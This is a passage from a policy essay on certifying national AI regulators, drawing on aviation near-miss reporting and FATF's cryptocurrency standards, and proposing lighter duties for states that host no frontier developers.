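The certifier would therefore have to learn from events that come before a disaster. Aviation does this by collecting and investigating reports of near misses, often promising not to punish the people who report them. AI regulators could count how many dangerous capabilities and security failures they found before a model's release, and how many they learned about afterwards from someone else. A regulator that kept finding problems late would look weak even if nobody had been hurt. These figures would be useful only if developers and regulators reported honestly, and a trade penalty gives both a reason not to.

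Because AI standards are unsettled, the cryptocurrency record is the best guide to how quickly countries would meet them. AI regulators would start with less, because FATF could adapt rules it had written for banks, and a payment is much easier to define than a dangerous capability. If the IAIO took seven years to get a third of its members to an acceptable level, most of its first standard would be out of date by then. The parts on basic powers should last longer, because a government will still need to know where the large data centres are and be able to stop a training run, whichever tests developers use.

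The costs of certification are harder to justify for states with no frontier developer than they are in finance. A weak bank regulator in a small country can let criminals move billions, but a weak AI regulator in a country without large data centres can do little harm. The certifier could ask such a state only to keep records of advanced chips and to have a law ready in case a developer arrives. The state would avoid most of the expense of a technical agency, and auditors could spend their time in the few countries where a failure could do serious damage.
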